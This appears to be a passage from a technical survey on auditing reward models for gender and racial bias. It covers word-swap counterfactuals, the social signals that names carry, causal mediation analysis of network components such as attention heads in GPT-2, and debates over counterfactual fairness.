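Demir and colleagues avoided these problems by using a fixed rule, instead of a language model, to convert responses written for one group into responses for the other. The rule swaps whole words from a list. For gender, it swaps nouns, pronouns and titles, such as "mother" and "father", "she" and "he", or "Ms." and "Mr." For race, it swaps only the words "black" and "white".

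The rule makes all the replacements in one pass, so "men and women" becomes "women and men" and not "women and women". Because "her" can correspond to "him" or "his", the rule uses the neighbouring words to choose between them. For example, it turns "I gave her the report, and her manager approved it" into "I gave him the report, and his manager approved it." It does not change quotations, code, web and email addresses, or phrases such as "Black Friday" and "white wine".

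Applying the rule twice restores the original text, so rewriting twice would be pointless. The rule does not correct typos or change the tone, and it gives the same result every time.

It has other faults, which Demir and colleagues list:

- It does not change names or indirect cues. "Mary should call her doctor" becomes "Mary should call his doctor", and a reward model may give that a low score for being confusing.
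- It changes every word on its list, even when the word refers to someone else. In one of their own examples, a man who emails Mr. Smith becomes a woman who emails Ms. Smith.
- It can choose the wrong pronoun in unusual sentences.

A language model could handle many of these cases. Demir and colleagues decided against one because using it to convert every response during training would have been slow, and because it might have introduced demographic changes of its own. Speed matters less when measuring a reward model's bias, so a sensible compromise would be to apply the rule and then have a person discard the pairs that no longer make sense.

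### What names signal besides race

Replacing a name in a text can change more than the person's apparent race. Social scientists have studied this problem because many of their experiments on discrimination, known as audit studies, rely on names. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more calls for interviews than those with Black-sounding names. The researchers found little evidence that employers were inferring social class from the names.

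Later surveys give more reason for concern. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 11,530 people about 1,000 combinations of first and last names. On average, respondents thought people with Black or Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with White names.

In one of the surveys, Crabtree and colleagues also told respondents what degree the person had. Respondents still saw people with Black names as lower in class than people with White names and the same degree. The difference shrank considerably when the degree came from an Ivy League university, but did not disappear. In tests of reward models, an obvious way to separate race from class is to state the person's education in both texts. If reward models have learned the same associations as these respondents,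 doing so will not fully equalise class.

The surveys do not prove that class explains the employers' behaviour. Crabtree and colleagues point out that they prompted respondents to think about class, but nobody prompts hiring managers to do so.

Names also carry other information. *Signaling ethnic-national origin through names?* (Martiniello and Verhaeghe, 2022) found that respondents in Belgium rated Moroccan names as religious in 45.8% of cases and Belgian names in 11.5%, although around 40% of answers were "don't know". *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that respondents in the United States were about 20 percentage points less likely to think a person with a Hispanic name was a citizen than a person with a White name. Names also go in and out of fashion, so they suggest a person's age.

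Matching names on class by choosing ones that suggest a higher class may weaken the racial signal. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) found that people were less likely to recognise a name as Black if highly educated Black mothers chose it more often (e.g. Jalen or Nia) than if less educated Black mothers did (e.g. DaShawn or Tanisha).

Language models draw some of the same inferences, but they differ from one another. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked four models about 30 names, and all four identified the intended race every time. One model rated 93% of the Black names as lower in status, while another, from the Qwen family, rated none of them lower. Two of the models also rated the Black names as the least familiar, so a reward model might score a name lower because it is rare in the training data. Whether a name suggests class depends on the model, so researchers should check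 the names on the reward model's underlying language model as well as on people.

### Comparing the cues

Self-descriptions, pronouns, names and dialects each change a text in different ways.

| Cue | What changes in the wording | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description, such as "I am black." | A sentence is new or different | Length, a more personal tone, and attention to identity |
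| Pronoun or gendered noun | A few single words | Consistency with names or facts elsewhere in the text |
| First name | One word | Apparent class, education, religion, age and citizenship, and how familiar the name is |
| Dialect | Grammar, vocabulary and sometimes spelling throughout | Readability, formality and apparent region, plus any translation errors |

Swapping pronouns changes a text the least, but pronouns signal gender, not race. Researchers disagree about which cue best isolates race. Tonneau and colleagues consider explicit labels best, although users seldom state their race. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues warn that direct statements may convey even more besides race than names do, or prompt a different kind of reaction. They are concerned about human participants, who may guess the purpose of the experiment, but an unusual statement can also affect a reward model's score. Even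 "I am black." and "I am white.", which match in length and form, may not be equally common or appear in similar discussions.

The cues also differ in how clearly they convey race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked language models to infer the user's race from prompts with a cue to a Black user, two of the three models answered "Black" more than 99% of the time for explicit labels, but only about 5% to 36% of the time for names. Recognition was perfect in *AgentFairBench*, which gave the models each name alone instead of in a request for advice. A name could therefore have little effect on a score because the model barely detected the person's race, rather than because race has little influence on the model.

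Dialect has the opposite drawback, because it also changes many other features of the text. Tonneau and colleagues found that the type of cue explained 45% of the variation in their prompts' reading level, and that dialect lowered that level. Reading level helped predict the models' answers in all nine combinations of model and task, even after the researchers accounted for the race the cue was meant to convey.

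### The effect of a cue and the effect of race

If changing "Emily" to "Lakisha" in a response lowers its score from 4.0 to 3.7, the effect of the name in that text is exactly −0.3. Averaging over many pairs gives the effect of the change in that collection of texts, and the result extends to similar texts if the collection is a representative sample.

Calling the −0.3 an effect of race requires assuming that changing the name affects the score only through the race it suggests. The evidence on names makes this doubtful. *What's in a Name?* (2024), an audit of language models, likewise notes that its experiment identifies the effect of names on a model's output, not directly the effect of race. The result can still matter legally, because US law recognises disparate impact, in which a practice that does not refer to race disadvantages a racial group. A penalty for names common among Black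 people could do this whether or not the model represents race.

Some researchers would object to separating class from race at all. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues note that assuming a Black person is poor may be part of how racial discrimination works. If so, holding class constant would remove some of the effect an audit is meant to measure. Which effect is relevant depends on the purpose of the audit and on whether race can be treated as a cause.

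Using several cues is a partial safeguard, because each adds different extra information to the text. If names, self-descriptions and dialect all lowered scores for the same group, a single side effect, such as an unfamiliar name or unusual grammar, would not easily explain the whole pattern. In the tests by Tonneau and colleagues, however, the cues often disagreed. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue favoured Black users while another favoured White users, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Judged against the direction most cues agreed on, an audit using only one cue would have got the direction of the racial difference wrong about a third of the time.

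## Direct and indirect effects through a model's internal parts

Comparing a well-matched pair of texts shows how much a cue changes the score, but not how much of that change passes through any one part of the network. Epidemiologists have a similar problem. A drug may act on a disease directly and also cause headaches, and the aspirin patients take for the headaches may affect the disease too. Causal mediation analysis defines these direct and indirect effects separately, and researchers now apply the same definitions to neural networks.

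### Four effects in one example

Suppose that a reward model contains an activation M, which researchers suspect of representing race. B stands for everything else in the network that carries information about the cue to the score without passing through M. Both are 0 for a text without the cue and 1 for the same text with it, and the score is

r = 4 + 0.1M + 0.1B + 0.3MB

M and B each add 0.1 on their own. The last term adds another 0.3 only when both are 1, as might happen if a later layer responded to the combination.

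| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| M = 0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| M = 1 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Ordinary texts produce only two of these scores, 4.0 without the cue and 4.5 with it. To get the other two, a researcher has to change M or B alone.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defines the effects that such changes can measure. Y(x, m) is the score when the cue is x (0 for absent, 1 for present) and M has the value m. M(x) is the value M takes on its own when the cue is x.

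| Effect | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 4.5 − 4.0 = 0.5 |
| Controlled direct effect at m | Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) | 0.1 for m = 0, and 0.4 for m = 1 |
| Natural direct effect | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 4.1 − 4.0 = 0.1 |
| Natural indirect effect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 4.1 − 4.0 = 0.1 |

The two direct effects differ in how the mediator's value is set. For a controlled direct effect, the investigator gives every patient the same dose of aspirin, while for the natural direct effect, each patient takes the dose they would have taken without the drug. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug, which works for them only in combination with aspirin. This patient's natural direct effect is zero, because they take no aspirin without treatment, but their controlled direct effect at a normal dose of aspirin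 is not zero.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) estimated a controlled direct effect in reward models by fixing neurons linked to features such as length at their median values. The size of this effect can depend on the value chosen. In the example, the gap between the two texts would be 0.25 if M were fixed at 0.5, but 0.1 if M were fixed at 0.

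Pearl's scheme has no controlled indirect effect, because holding variables fixed cannot block a direct path that has no variables on it. In a network, the direct path also consists of activations, so a researcher can hold B fixed and let only M change.

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to 0.2, although the total effect is 0.5. The remaining 0.3 is the interaction, which appears only when M and B change together. Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change, from cue to no cue. Here, removing the cue while holding M at 1 lowers the score from 4.5 to 4.1, so the total effect is 0.1 − (−0.4) = 0.5. In a linear model, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

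Interaction can account for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so both natural effects are zero even though the treatment works. A reward model with the score r = 4 + 0.5MB would behave the same way.

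### Noising, denoising and the meaning of "natural"

Researchers can patch M in two directions, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) showed that these measure different quantities. Here, the original text contains the cue and the comparison text does not.

| | Text that the model runs on | Change to M | Score before and after | Effect of M | Share of the total effect |
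|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Without the cue | From 0 to 1 | 4.0 and 4.1 | 0.1 | 20% |
| Noising | With the cue | From 1 to 0 | 4.5 and 4.1 | 0.4 | 80% |

The gap between the two results is the interaction, which one can calculate from all four scores:

interaction = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0, M(0)) = 4.5 − 4.1 − 4.1 + 4.0 = 0.3

One team could therefore report that the suspected race activation, M, accounts for 20% of the gap in scores, and another that it accounts for 80%, without either making a mistake. The 20% comes from denoising, which measures how large the gap would be if only M responded to the cue. The 80% comes from noising, which measures how much of the gap would disappear if M stopped responding and everything else carried on as before. Someone deciding whether to remove M needs the 80%. Dividing the interaction equally between M and B would give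 50%, but the equal split is a convention and the result measures neither effect.

Two papers that each report a "natural indirect effect" may have measured different things. Pearl's natural indirect effect is the 0.1 that denoising measures. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call this the pure indirect effect and use "natural indirect effect" for the 0.4 that noising measures, following a convention that goes back to the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls the first quantity the pure natural indirect effect and the second the total natural indirect effect. Including "pure" or "total" is safer because it makes clear which quantity is meant.

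Interpretability researchers usually compare a clean text with a corrupted one, where the clean text is the original. When two texts differ only in whether the author is called Emily or Lakisha, neither is the original. Swapping the "clean" and "corrupted" labels turns noising into denoising, and M's share under "noising" drops from 80% to 20%. A result is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also say which text the model was running on when they patched it.

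Epidemiologists sometimes divide the total effect into more parts. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes VanderWeele's four-part division, which starts with a controlled direct effect, the effect when M is fixed at a level the investigator chooses. With M fixed at 0.5, the parts in the example are a controlled direct effect of 0.25, a correction of −0.15 because M is actually 0 without the cue, a pure indirect effect of 0.1 and a mediated interaction of 0.3. Choosing a different level changes only the first two parts.

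### What is easier in a network than in people

Natural effects are hard to study in people because they concern the same person in two situations at once. To measure the drug's indirect effect, a researcher would have to leave a patient untreated but give them the aspirin they would have taken if treated. As Pearl notes, the researcher can't find out that dose without treating the patient. Randomly assigning people to two groups does not help, since each person is in only one of them.

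Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that if the exposure and the intermediate variable interact to cause a disease, researchers cannot separate the direct from the indirect effect, even in a trial that randomises both. Researchers can still estimate the fraction of exposure-caused disease that they could prevent by controlling the intermediate. That fraction resembles the 80% in the example, where fixing M at 0 shrinks the gap from 0.5 to 0.1.

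Pearl's solution for human studies is to assume that, among people who share certain measured characteristics, the value a person's mediator would have without treatment gives no further information about what their outcome would be under any combination of treatment and mediator. No experiment can check this directly, because it relates what happens to a person in one situation to what would happen to the same person in another.

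None of this is necessary in a network. Running both texts and then patching M in each direction gives all four scores exactly. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, point out that researchers can observe the output for the same sentence under any intervention, whereas a drug trial gives only one outcome per patient. Sampling error matters only when researchers generalise from the tested texts to others.

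### The recanting witness

Another difficulty arises when a variable lies both on the path of interest and on another path to the same outcome. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) illustrates this with the AIDS drug AZT. In its example, AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival. Patients with pneumonia also take antibiotics, which affect survival too. Researchers might want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it.

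Pneumonia then needs two values. Its direct effect on survival must use the value it has when a patient takes AZT, but its effect on the use of antibiotics must use the value it has when the patient does not. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness because its value on one path contradicts its value on another. They proved that even a complete set of experiments on a population cannot identify this kind of effect without further assumptions, such as that all the relationships are linear.

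Their proof uses two invented populations that no experiment can distinguish. The version below uses their numbers but adds the labels "ill" and "well". Each population has three groups of equal size.

| | First population, without and with treatment | Second population, without and with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Well, then ill | Ill, then ill |
| Group 2 | Ill, then well | Ill, then well |
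| Group 3 | Ill, then well | Well, then well |

In both populations, two thirds of people are ill without treatment and one third are ill with it, so any trial would give the same result in both. But treatment changes everyone's health in the first population and only one third of people's health in the second. An effect that depends on how each person would fare both with and without treatment can therefore differ between the populations.

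Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that every component of a transformer has a recanting witness. The witness is the residual stream, which feeds into the component and also carries the same information past it to later layers. To isolate the path through M, the stream would have to contain the cue where it enters M but not where it bypasses M.

Despite the theorem, researchers can compute this effect in an open network, because they can read both values of the stream for the same pair of texts. Denoising does this, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that it gives exactly the effect along the paths through M. But researchers still have to choose which values the rest of the network takes while they measure the effect through M, and when M and B interact, that choice changes the measured effect.

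The combined state may also be artificial. In the example, M = 1 with B = 0 means that the suspected race activation is set as if the cue were present, while the rest of the network is set as if it were absent. Perhaps no text would put the network in that state. The network does produce a score of 4.1 there, but that score may reveal little about how the network treats real texts.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

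Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models in a study of gender bias in GPT-2 and several other models. They gave a model prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. The probability was 3.1% for "he" and 22.4% for "she", a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio, which was about 93 in this example.

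For the indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" but set one neuron to the value it had in the sentence about a man. This is denoising, and it matches Pearl's definition. They combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions and repeated the procedure for neurons throughout the network. The average total effect was 112 in the small version of GPT-2 but 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the association came from training rather than the network's structure.

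They also studied attention heads by changing "she" to "he" in sentences where the pronoun could refer to either of two people with different occupations. Patching 10 of the small model's 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them. The heads also acted almost independently. The sum of their separate effects differed from the effect of patching them all together by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model.

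By contrast, the separate effects of neurons in the small model added up to only 4.0, while patching all the neurons together gave the full effect of 112.3. Testing neurons one at a time and adding up the results would have missed almost the entire effect.

Part of this discrepancy probably comes from measuring bias as a ratio. If two neurons each tripled the ratio, each would have an effect of 2, for a sum of 4, but together they would multiply the ratio by nine, an effect of 8. On a logarithmic scale, their effects would add, with no interaction. Reward models raise the same issue, because under the Bradley-Terry formula the odds that one response beats another are e raised to the difference in their scores. Two activations whose effects on the score are additive therefore interact when a researcher measures the odds. Researchers who report an interaction should state which scale they used.

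For attention heads, Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total, which they considered surprising in such a non-linear network. They showed that the effects add up if a head's effect is the same in both versions of the sentence. This no-interaction condition fails in the running example, where M's effect is 0.1 in one text and 0.4 in the other. To test the condition, they plotted each head's effect in one version of a sentence against its effect in the other. The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04, so the condition held well on average. But the line explained only 78% of the variation (R² = 0.78), so interaction could still be substantial in particular heads or sentences.

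### How large the interaction can be

Vaidvanathan and colleagues derived a formula that helps to explain this result. Let δ_M be the change that the cue causes in the component's output, and δ_B the change it causes in everything that bypasses the component. Both are vectors in the residual stream. Let Ψ be the function that the rest of the network computes from the stream. Then

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

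|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest curvature of Ψ)

H is a matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the region between the four runs. It measures how much the effect of moving in one direction changes with movement in another. The interaction is therefore small if the cue barely moves the component, if it barely moves the bypass, or if the rest of the network is nearly linear over that range. In the running example, M and B each move by 1 and the curvature is 0.3, so the interaction is 1 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. If the cue moved M only half as far, the interaction would be 0.15.

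Vaidvanathan and colleagues think that Vig and colleagues saw so little interaction because replacing "she" with "he" is a small change. Translating a whole response into African American Language changes many more words and could move the activations much further. The formula sets only an upper limit on the interaction, so a large change makes a large interaction possible but does not guarantee one.

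A component's position in the network also affects how much it can interact with other components. In a reward model with a linear readout, the output of the last MLP can interact with the rest of the stream only through the rescaling step before the readout. In a model with a non-linear head, it can also interact through the head. Earlier components have more opportunity to interact because they feed into many non-linear layers.

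Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested how much the direction of patching matters by ranking all attention heads by their effects under noising and again under denoising, then comparing the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical. In the small version of GPT-2, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the texts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. It was only 0.603 for a gender-bias task taken from Vig and colleagues, and about 0.51 for two tasks with larger differences between the texts. On those two tasks, it fell as low as 0.15 and 0.10 in larger versions of GPT-2.

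The figure for gender bias is the most relevant to an audit, because it means the list of heads most responsible for a gender gap could look quite different depending on the direction of patching. The correlation covers all heads, including many that may have almost no effect, so it may exaggerate the disagreement about the most important ones. Still, the near-perfect correlation for subject-verb agreement shows that unimportant heads do not always lower it much. All these figures come from language models, and those for reward models could be higher or lower.

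The usual test beds for patching methods may hide the problem. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers compiled from explicit programs, which researchers use because the correct explanation for each is known in advance. In 99 of them, the interaction was practically zero for every component and every pair of inputs, so a method can do well on these networks without handling much interaction.

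### Backup components

Redundant components are among the hardest to detect. Suppose the score in the example were instead

r = 4 + 0.4M + 0.4B − 0.4MB

Either M or B is now enough to raise the score to 4.4, and having both adds nothing more. Noising M has no effect because B still supplies the full 0.4, so a researcher who tried only noising would conclude that M doesn't affect the score. Denoising M would show an effect of 0.4, the entire gap. With the score r = 4 + 0.5MB, the reverse happens. Denoising M has no effect and noising it removes the whole gap, so neither method is reliable on its own.

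Vaidvanathan and colleagues found both patterns in a well-studied task for GPT-2, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier researchers had identified 26 attention heads that carry out the task and grouped them by function. "Name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output, and other heads detect which name is repeated. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used comparison texts with different names, none of them repeated, and measured how strongly the model favoured the correct name over the repeated one.

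| Head | Function | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Copies the correct name | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Copies the correct name | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |

The first head ranks first of all 144 by denoising but twelfth by noising. The second head ranks second by denoising but 142nd by noising, and its effect changes sign. The third head ranks second by noising but seems almost irrelevant by denoising, because it has very little effect without the other heads that use its output.

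Some heads help only when others are disabled. The earlier researchers discovered these by disabling groups of heads at once, and called them backup name movers. One of them, head 2 in layer 10, had an effect of only 0.05 in the intact model, but 0.31 after Vaidvanathan and colleagues disabled the three main name movers. Another, head 2 in layer 11, normally hurt performance by 0.36 but improved it by 0.24 once the main name movers were disabled.

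One might hope to find the backups by looking for heads with a negative interaction, since this can be a sign of redundancy. That does not work reliably. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had negative interactions, yet disabling the name movers hardly changed their effects. A head's interaction score reflects its relationship with the whole of the rest of the network, not with any particular component. To measure the relationship between two components, one has to disable both:

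effect of disabling A and B together = effect of A + effect of B + interaction between A and B

In another task, disabling one MLP lowered the model's performance by 0.374 and disabling a second lowered it by 0.517. Disabling both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops. Each MLP partly compensated when the other was disabled, so testing them separately understated how much the model relied on the pair.

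Testing every combination of components soon becomes impractical. The small version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets. In a reward model, a test of an activation suspected of representing race may find no effect because another component performs the same function.

### Is interaction a defect?

Vaidvanathan and colleagues regard interaction as a real feature of the network and a useful diagnostic, not as a sign that patching is a faulty measurement. They disagree that researchers should subtract it to find a component's true effect. Subtracting it leaves the pure indirect effect, and ranking heads by that would have left out almost all the heads that detect the repeated name. Of the nine heads that detect the name or support its detection, noising placed all nine among the top 26, while denoising placed only one there.

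Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015), which treats interaction as having its own medical meaning. They also cite a study of the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in which drinking alcohol appeared to promote infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones. An average over all ages would have hidden this difference. Similarly, an activation might raise scores for women in answers about nursing and lower them in answers about engineering.

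A positive interaction means that M has more effect when the rest of the network is also responding to the cue, as in the running example. A negative interaction means that M has less effect then, which often indicates that it overlaps with other components. But Vaidvanathan and colleagues could interpret these signs in GPT-2 largely because earlier researchers had already worked out what the heads do. They warn that functions may not divide so neatly between components in other networks, and that researchers still need to test components in combination even after measuring interaction.

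Their argument is persuasive as a defence of patching, since both directions measure something real. But the percentage of a score gap that "goes through" a race activation is well defined only if the interaction is close to zero. A researcher can check this for each pair of texts with two patched runs. An average interaction near zero is not enough, because positive interactions in some pairs can cancel negative ones in others. For 22 of the 26 heads in the name task, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across pairs was larger than its average.

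When the interaction is not close to zero, reporting the effect of M alone, the effect of B alone, and the interaction is more informative than any percentage.

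## Counterfactual fairness and the question of which paths are unfair

Mediation analysis can measure how much of a score gap passes through an activation, but deciding whether the gap is unfair requires a standard of fairness. The best-known causal standard is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). Under this standard, a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group.

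### The definition, applied to one response

The definition needs a causal model with three parts: observed variables, background variables that none of the observed ones cause, and equations that compute each observed variable from its causes. Let A be the protected attribute, X the person's other observed features, U the background factors and Ŷ the decision. The decision is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome y and every alternative value a′,

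P( Ŷ with A set to a, given U = y | X = x, A = a ) = P( Ŷ with A set to a′, given U = y | X = x, A = a )

Both sides concern the same person, whose actual features are x and a. Only the value of A used to compute the decision differs.

Suppose a woman writes a forum answer that begins "I am a woman." and contains four hedging phrases such as "perhaps". In an invented causal model, every writer states their gender, and

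X = 1 + 2A + U

r = 5 − 0.2X − 0.1N

Here X is the number of hedges, A is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, U is the writer's personal caution, and N is 1 if the text says that the writer is a woman. The score r plays the part of the decision. Her answer scores 5 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 4.1. Kusner and colleagues compute the counterfactual in three steps:

1. Infer the background factors from what was observed. Since 4 = 1 + 2 + U, her caution is U = 1.
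2. Change the attribute, setting A to 0.
3. Recompute everything that depends on it. She now says she is a man, so N = 0, and she uses 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 hedges. The score is 5 − 0.4 = 4.6.

The scores differ by 0.5, so this reward model is not counterfactually fair to her. If the evidence did not determine U exactly, step 1 would give a probability distribution over its values, and step 3 would give a distribution of scores.

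### How a word swap differs

If a researcher changes only "I am a woman." to "I am a man.", the four hedges remain and the score rises by 0.1, to 5 − 0.8 = 4.2. This change does not capture the other 0.4, which comes from hedges the writer would not have used as a man.

In this model, a man who writes four hedges has U = 3, so the swap compares her with a much more cautious man, not with herself as a man. Kusner and colleagues also point out that people who differ in A but share the same X usually differ in U.

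A swap can also change a score that satisfies the definition of counterfactual fairness. Let the score be r = 5 − 0.2X + 0.4N. The woman's answer scores 4.6, and so does the answer she would have written as a man, because the bonus for saying she is a woman exactly offsets the penalty for her extra hedges. Swapping only the statement lowers the score to 4.2.

Kusner and colleagues prove a similar result for car insurance. In their example, people of one race more often drive red cars, and aggressive drivers also like red cars, but race has no effect on accidents. A linear predictor that uses only the car's colour is unfair, but adding race makes it fair because the race term cancels the influence of race on colour. Hiding the attribute from a model can therefore make it less fair by this standard.

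The result is awkward for reward models, whose only input is text. If nothing in an answer reveals the writer's gender, the model cannot correct for the extra hedges, so it can satisfy the definition only by ignoring hedges.

Demir and colleagues start from the same definition but change only the demographic words in a prompt, and they call the resulting criterion counterfactual invariance. This word swap suits the study of a network because it requires no theory of how people would have written if their demographics were different. However, a reward model that satisfies counterfactual invariance could still fail the original definition.

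### What the data cannot settle

The counterfactual score of 4.6 depends on the assumed equation for hedges. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such equations generally can't be tested, even by experimenting on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, shows how much can depend on the choice. Silva is one of the four people who proposed counterfactual fairness. His example, applied to hedging, measures each person in standard deviations from the average for their own gender. Let ρ be the correlation between how much a person would hedge as a woman and as a man, and assume that the two amounts follow a joint normal distribution. For a woman at +1, the amount she would hedge as a man then has

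mean = ρ and variance = 1 − ρ²

If ρ is 1, she would be at +1 among men too. If ρ is 0, her hedging as a woman gives no information about her hedging as a man. Nobody can measure ρ, because nobody writes the same answer both as a woman and as a man. The equation X = 1 + 2A + U assumes that ρ is 1, since it uses the same U for her as a woman and as a man.

Data can sometimes limit the range of a counterfactual quantity even when they do not identify its exact value. Suppose a developer keeps responses to a prompt that score above a threshold, and 50% of women's responses and 70% of men's pass. Suppose also that no hidden factor influences both gender and writing. Of every 100 women, 70 would then have passed had they been men. At most 50 of those 70 are women who did pass, so at least 20 are among the 50 who failed. Between 40% and 100% of the women who failed would therefore have passed had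 they been men, and the pass rates cannot narrow this range further. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a method that bounds effects along particular causal paths when the data do not identify them.

The strength of the assumptions also affects accuracy. Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades for 21,790 law students from their earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They believed that race and sex affected both predictors, so they could not use the earlier grades or exam scores directly. For one fair model, they assumed that a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, influences all the grades. For another, they made the stronger assumption that each grade equals the effects of race and sex plus an independent remainder, and used the remainders to make predictions.

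The typical error was 0.929 with the knowledge variable and 0.918 with the remainders, compared with 0.873 for a predictor that used everything. A predictor that left out race and sex but kept the raw scores had an error of 0.894, but it was not counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues checked fairness with data simulated from their own knowledge model, so the check assumes that the model is true and does not test it.

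### Does the definition reduce to demographic parity?

Demographic parity is a simpler standard. It requires decisions to have the same distribution in every group and needs no causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that it is practically the same as counterfactual fairness.

Half of their argument is widely accepted. If the background factors are independent of the attribute, both groups have the same mix of those factors. A decision that would be the same for each person in either group must then have the same distribution in both. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this for a model of university admissions without hidden common causes. Silva agrees in the simplest case but points out that the result can fail in other causal models. When it holds, auditors have a one-way test, since a difference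 between the groups' distributions rules out counterfactual fairness.

Rosenblatt and Witter prove the other half, that any decision rule with demographic parity can be turned into a counterfactually fair one. They define the hidden background factor as the rule's own output. The decision then repeats the background factor, so changing the attribute cannot change the decision.

Silva objects that calling a number a background factor does not make it a cause. Suppose a reward model scores each response by how many standard deviations its hedging lies above or below the average for the writer's gender. If hedging is normally distributed in both groups, women's and men's scores have the same distribution. But a woman who scores +1 would have an expected score of ρ as a man, where ρ is the correlation between a writer's standardized hedging as a woman and as a man. The rule is therefore counterfactually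 fair to her only if ρ is 1.

Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they choose the causal model themselves, and they cite an earlier proof that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the model is given. An auditor cannot choose the model, because how a person would have written is a fact about that person. Silva therefore has the better argument. But Rosenblatt and Witter's proof does show a practical danger, because a developer who is free to pick the causal model can declare any rule with demographic parity counterfactually fair.

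### Whether race and sex can be causes

A deeper objection concerns the second step, changing the attribute. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In the 1970s, the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. Causal diagrams of the case show one path directly from sex to admission and another through department.

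Separating the arrows requires assuming that each could change without affecting the other. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this assumption treats sex as a purely physical trait that then produces social consequences. In their view, many of those consequences are part of what being a woman or a man means in a society. If learning to hedge is part of being a woman in the invented example, then A cannot be changed while everything else stays the same. They propose first modelling what makes up the social category, and only then debating which treatment of it is unfair.

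Kusner and colleagues addressed an older version of this concern in 2017. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific changes, some of which an experimenter could make individually, such as changing perceived race by randomising the names on job applications. Silva argues that even though race has many components, some meaningful aspect of it could still be a cause. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, also distinguish the concept of race or gender from the proxies available to an algorithm, such as a name.

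Tests of reward models can treat the cue, such as a name, as the cause, so they don't have to define what it would mean to change a person's race. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend their criticism to most interpretations of audit studies, and it is still unresolved whether a name's associations with social class count as part of race.

### Forbidding only some paths

Counterfactual fairness forbids any overall effect of the attribute on the decision, whichever paths it takes. This can be too strict. Kusner and colleagues suggest that if Berkeley's applicants chose their departments freely, a gap caused only by those choices might be acceptable. Path-specific fairness therefore forbids only effects along paths judged unfair. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that one version of path-specific fairness becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness if every path is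 forbidden.

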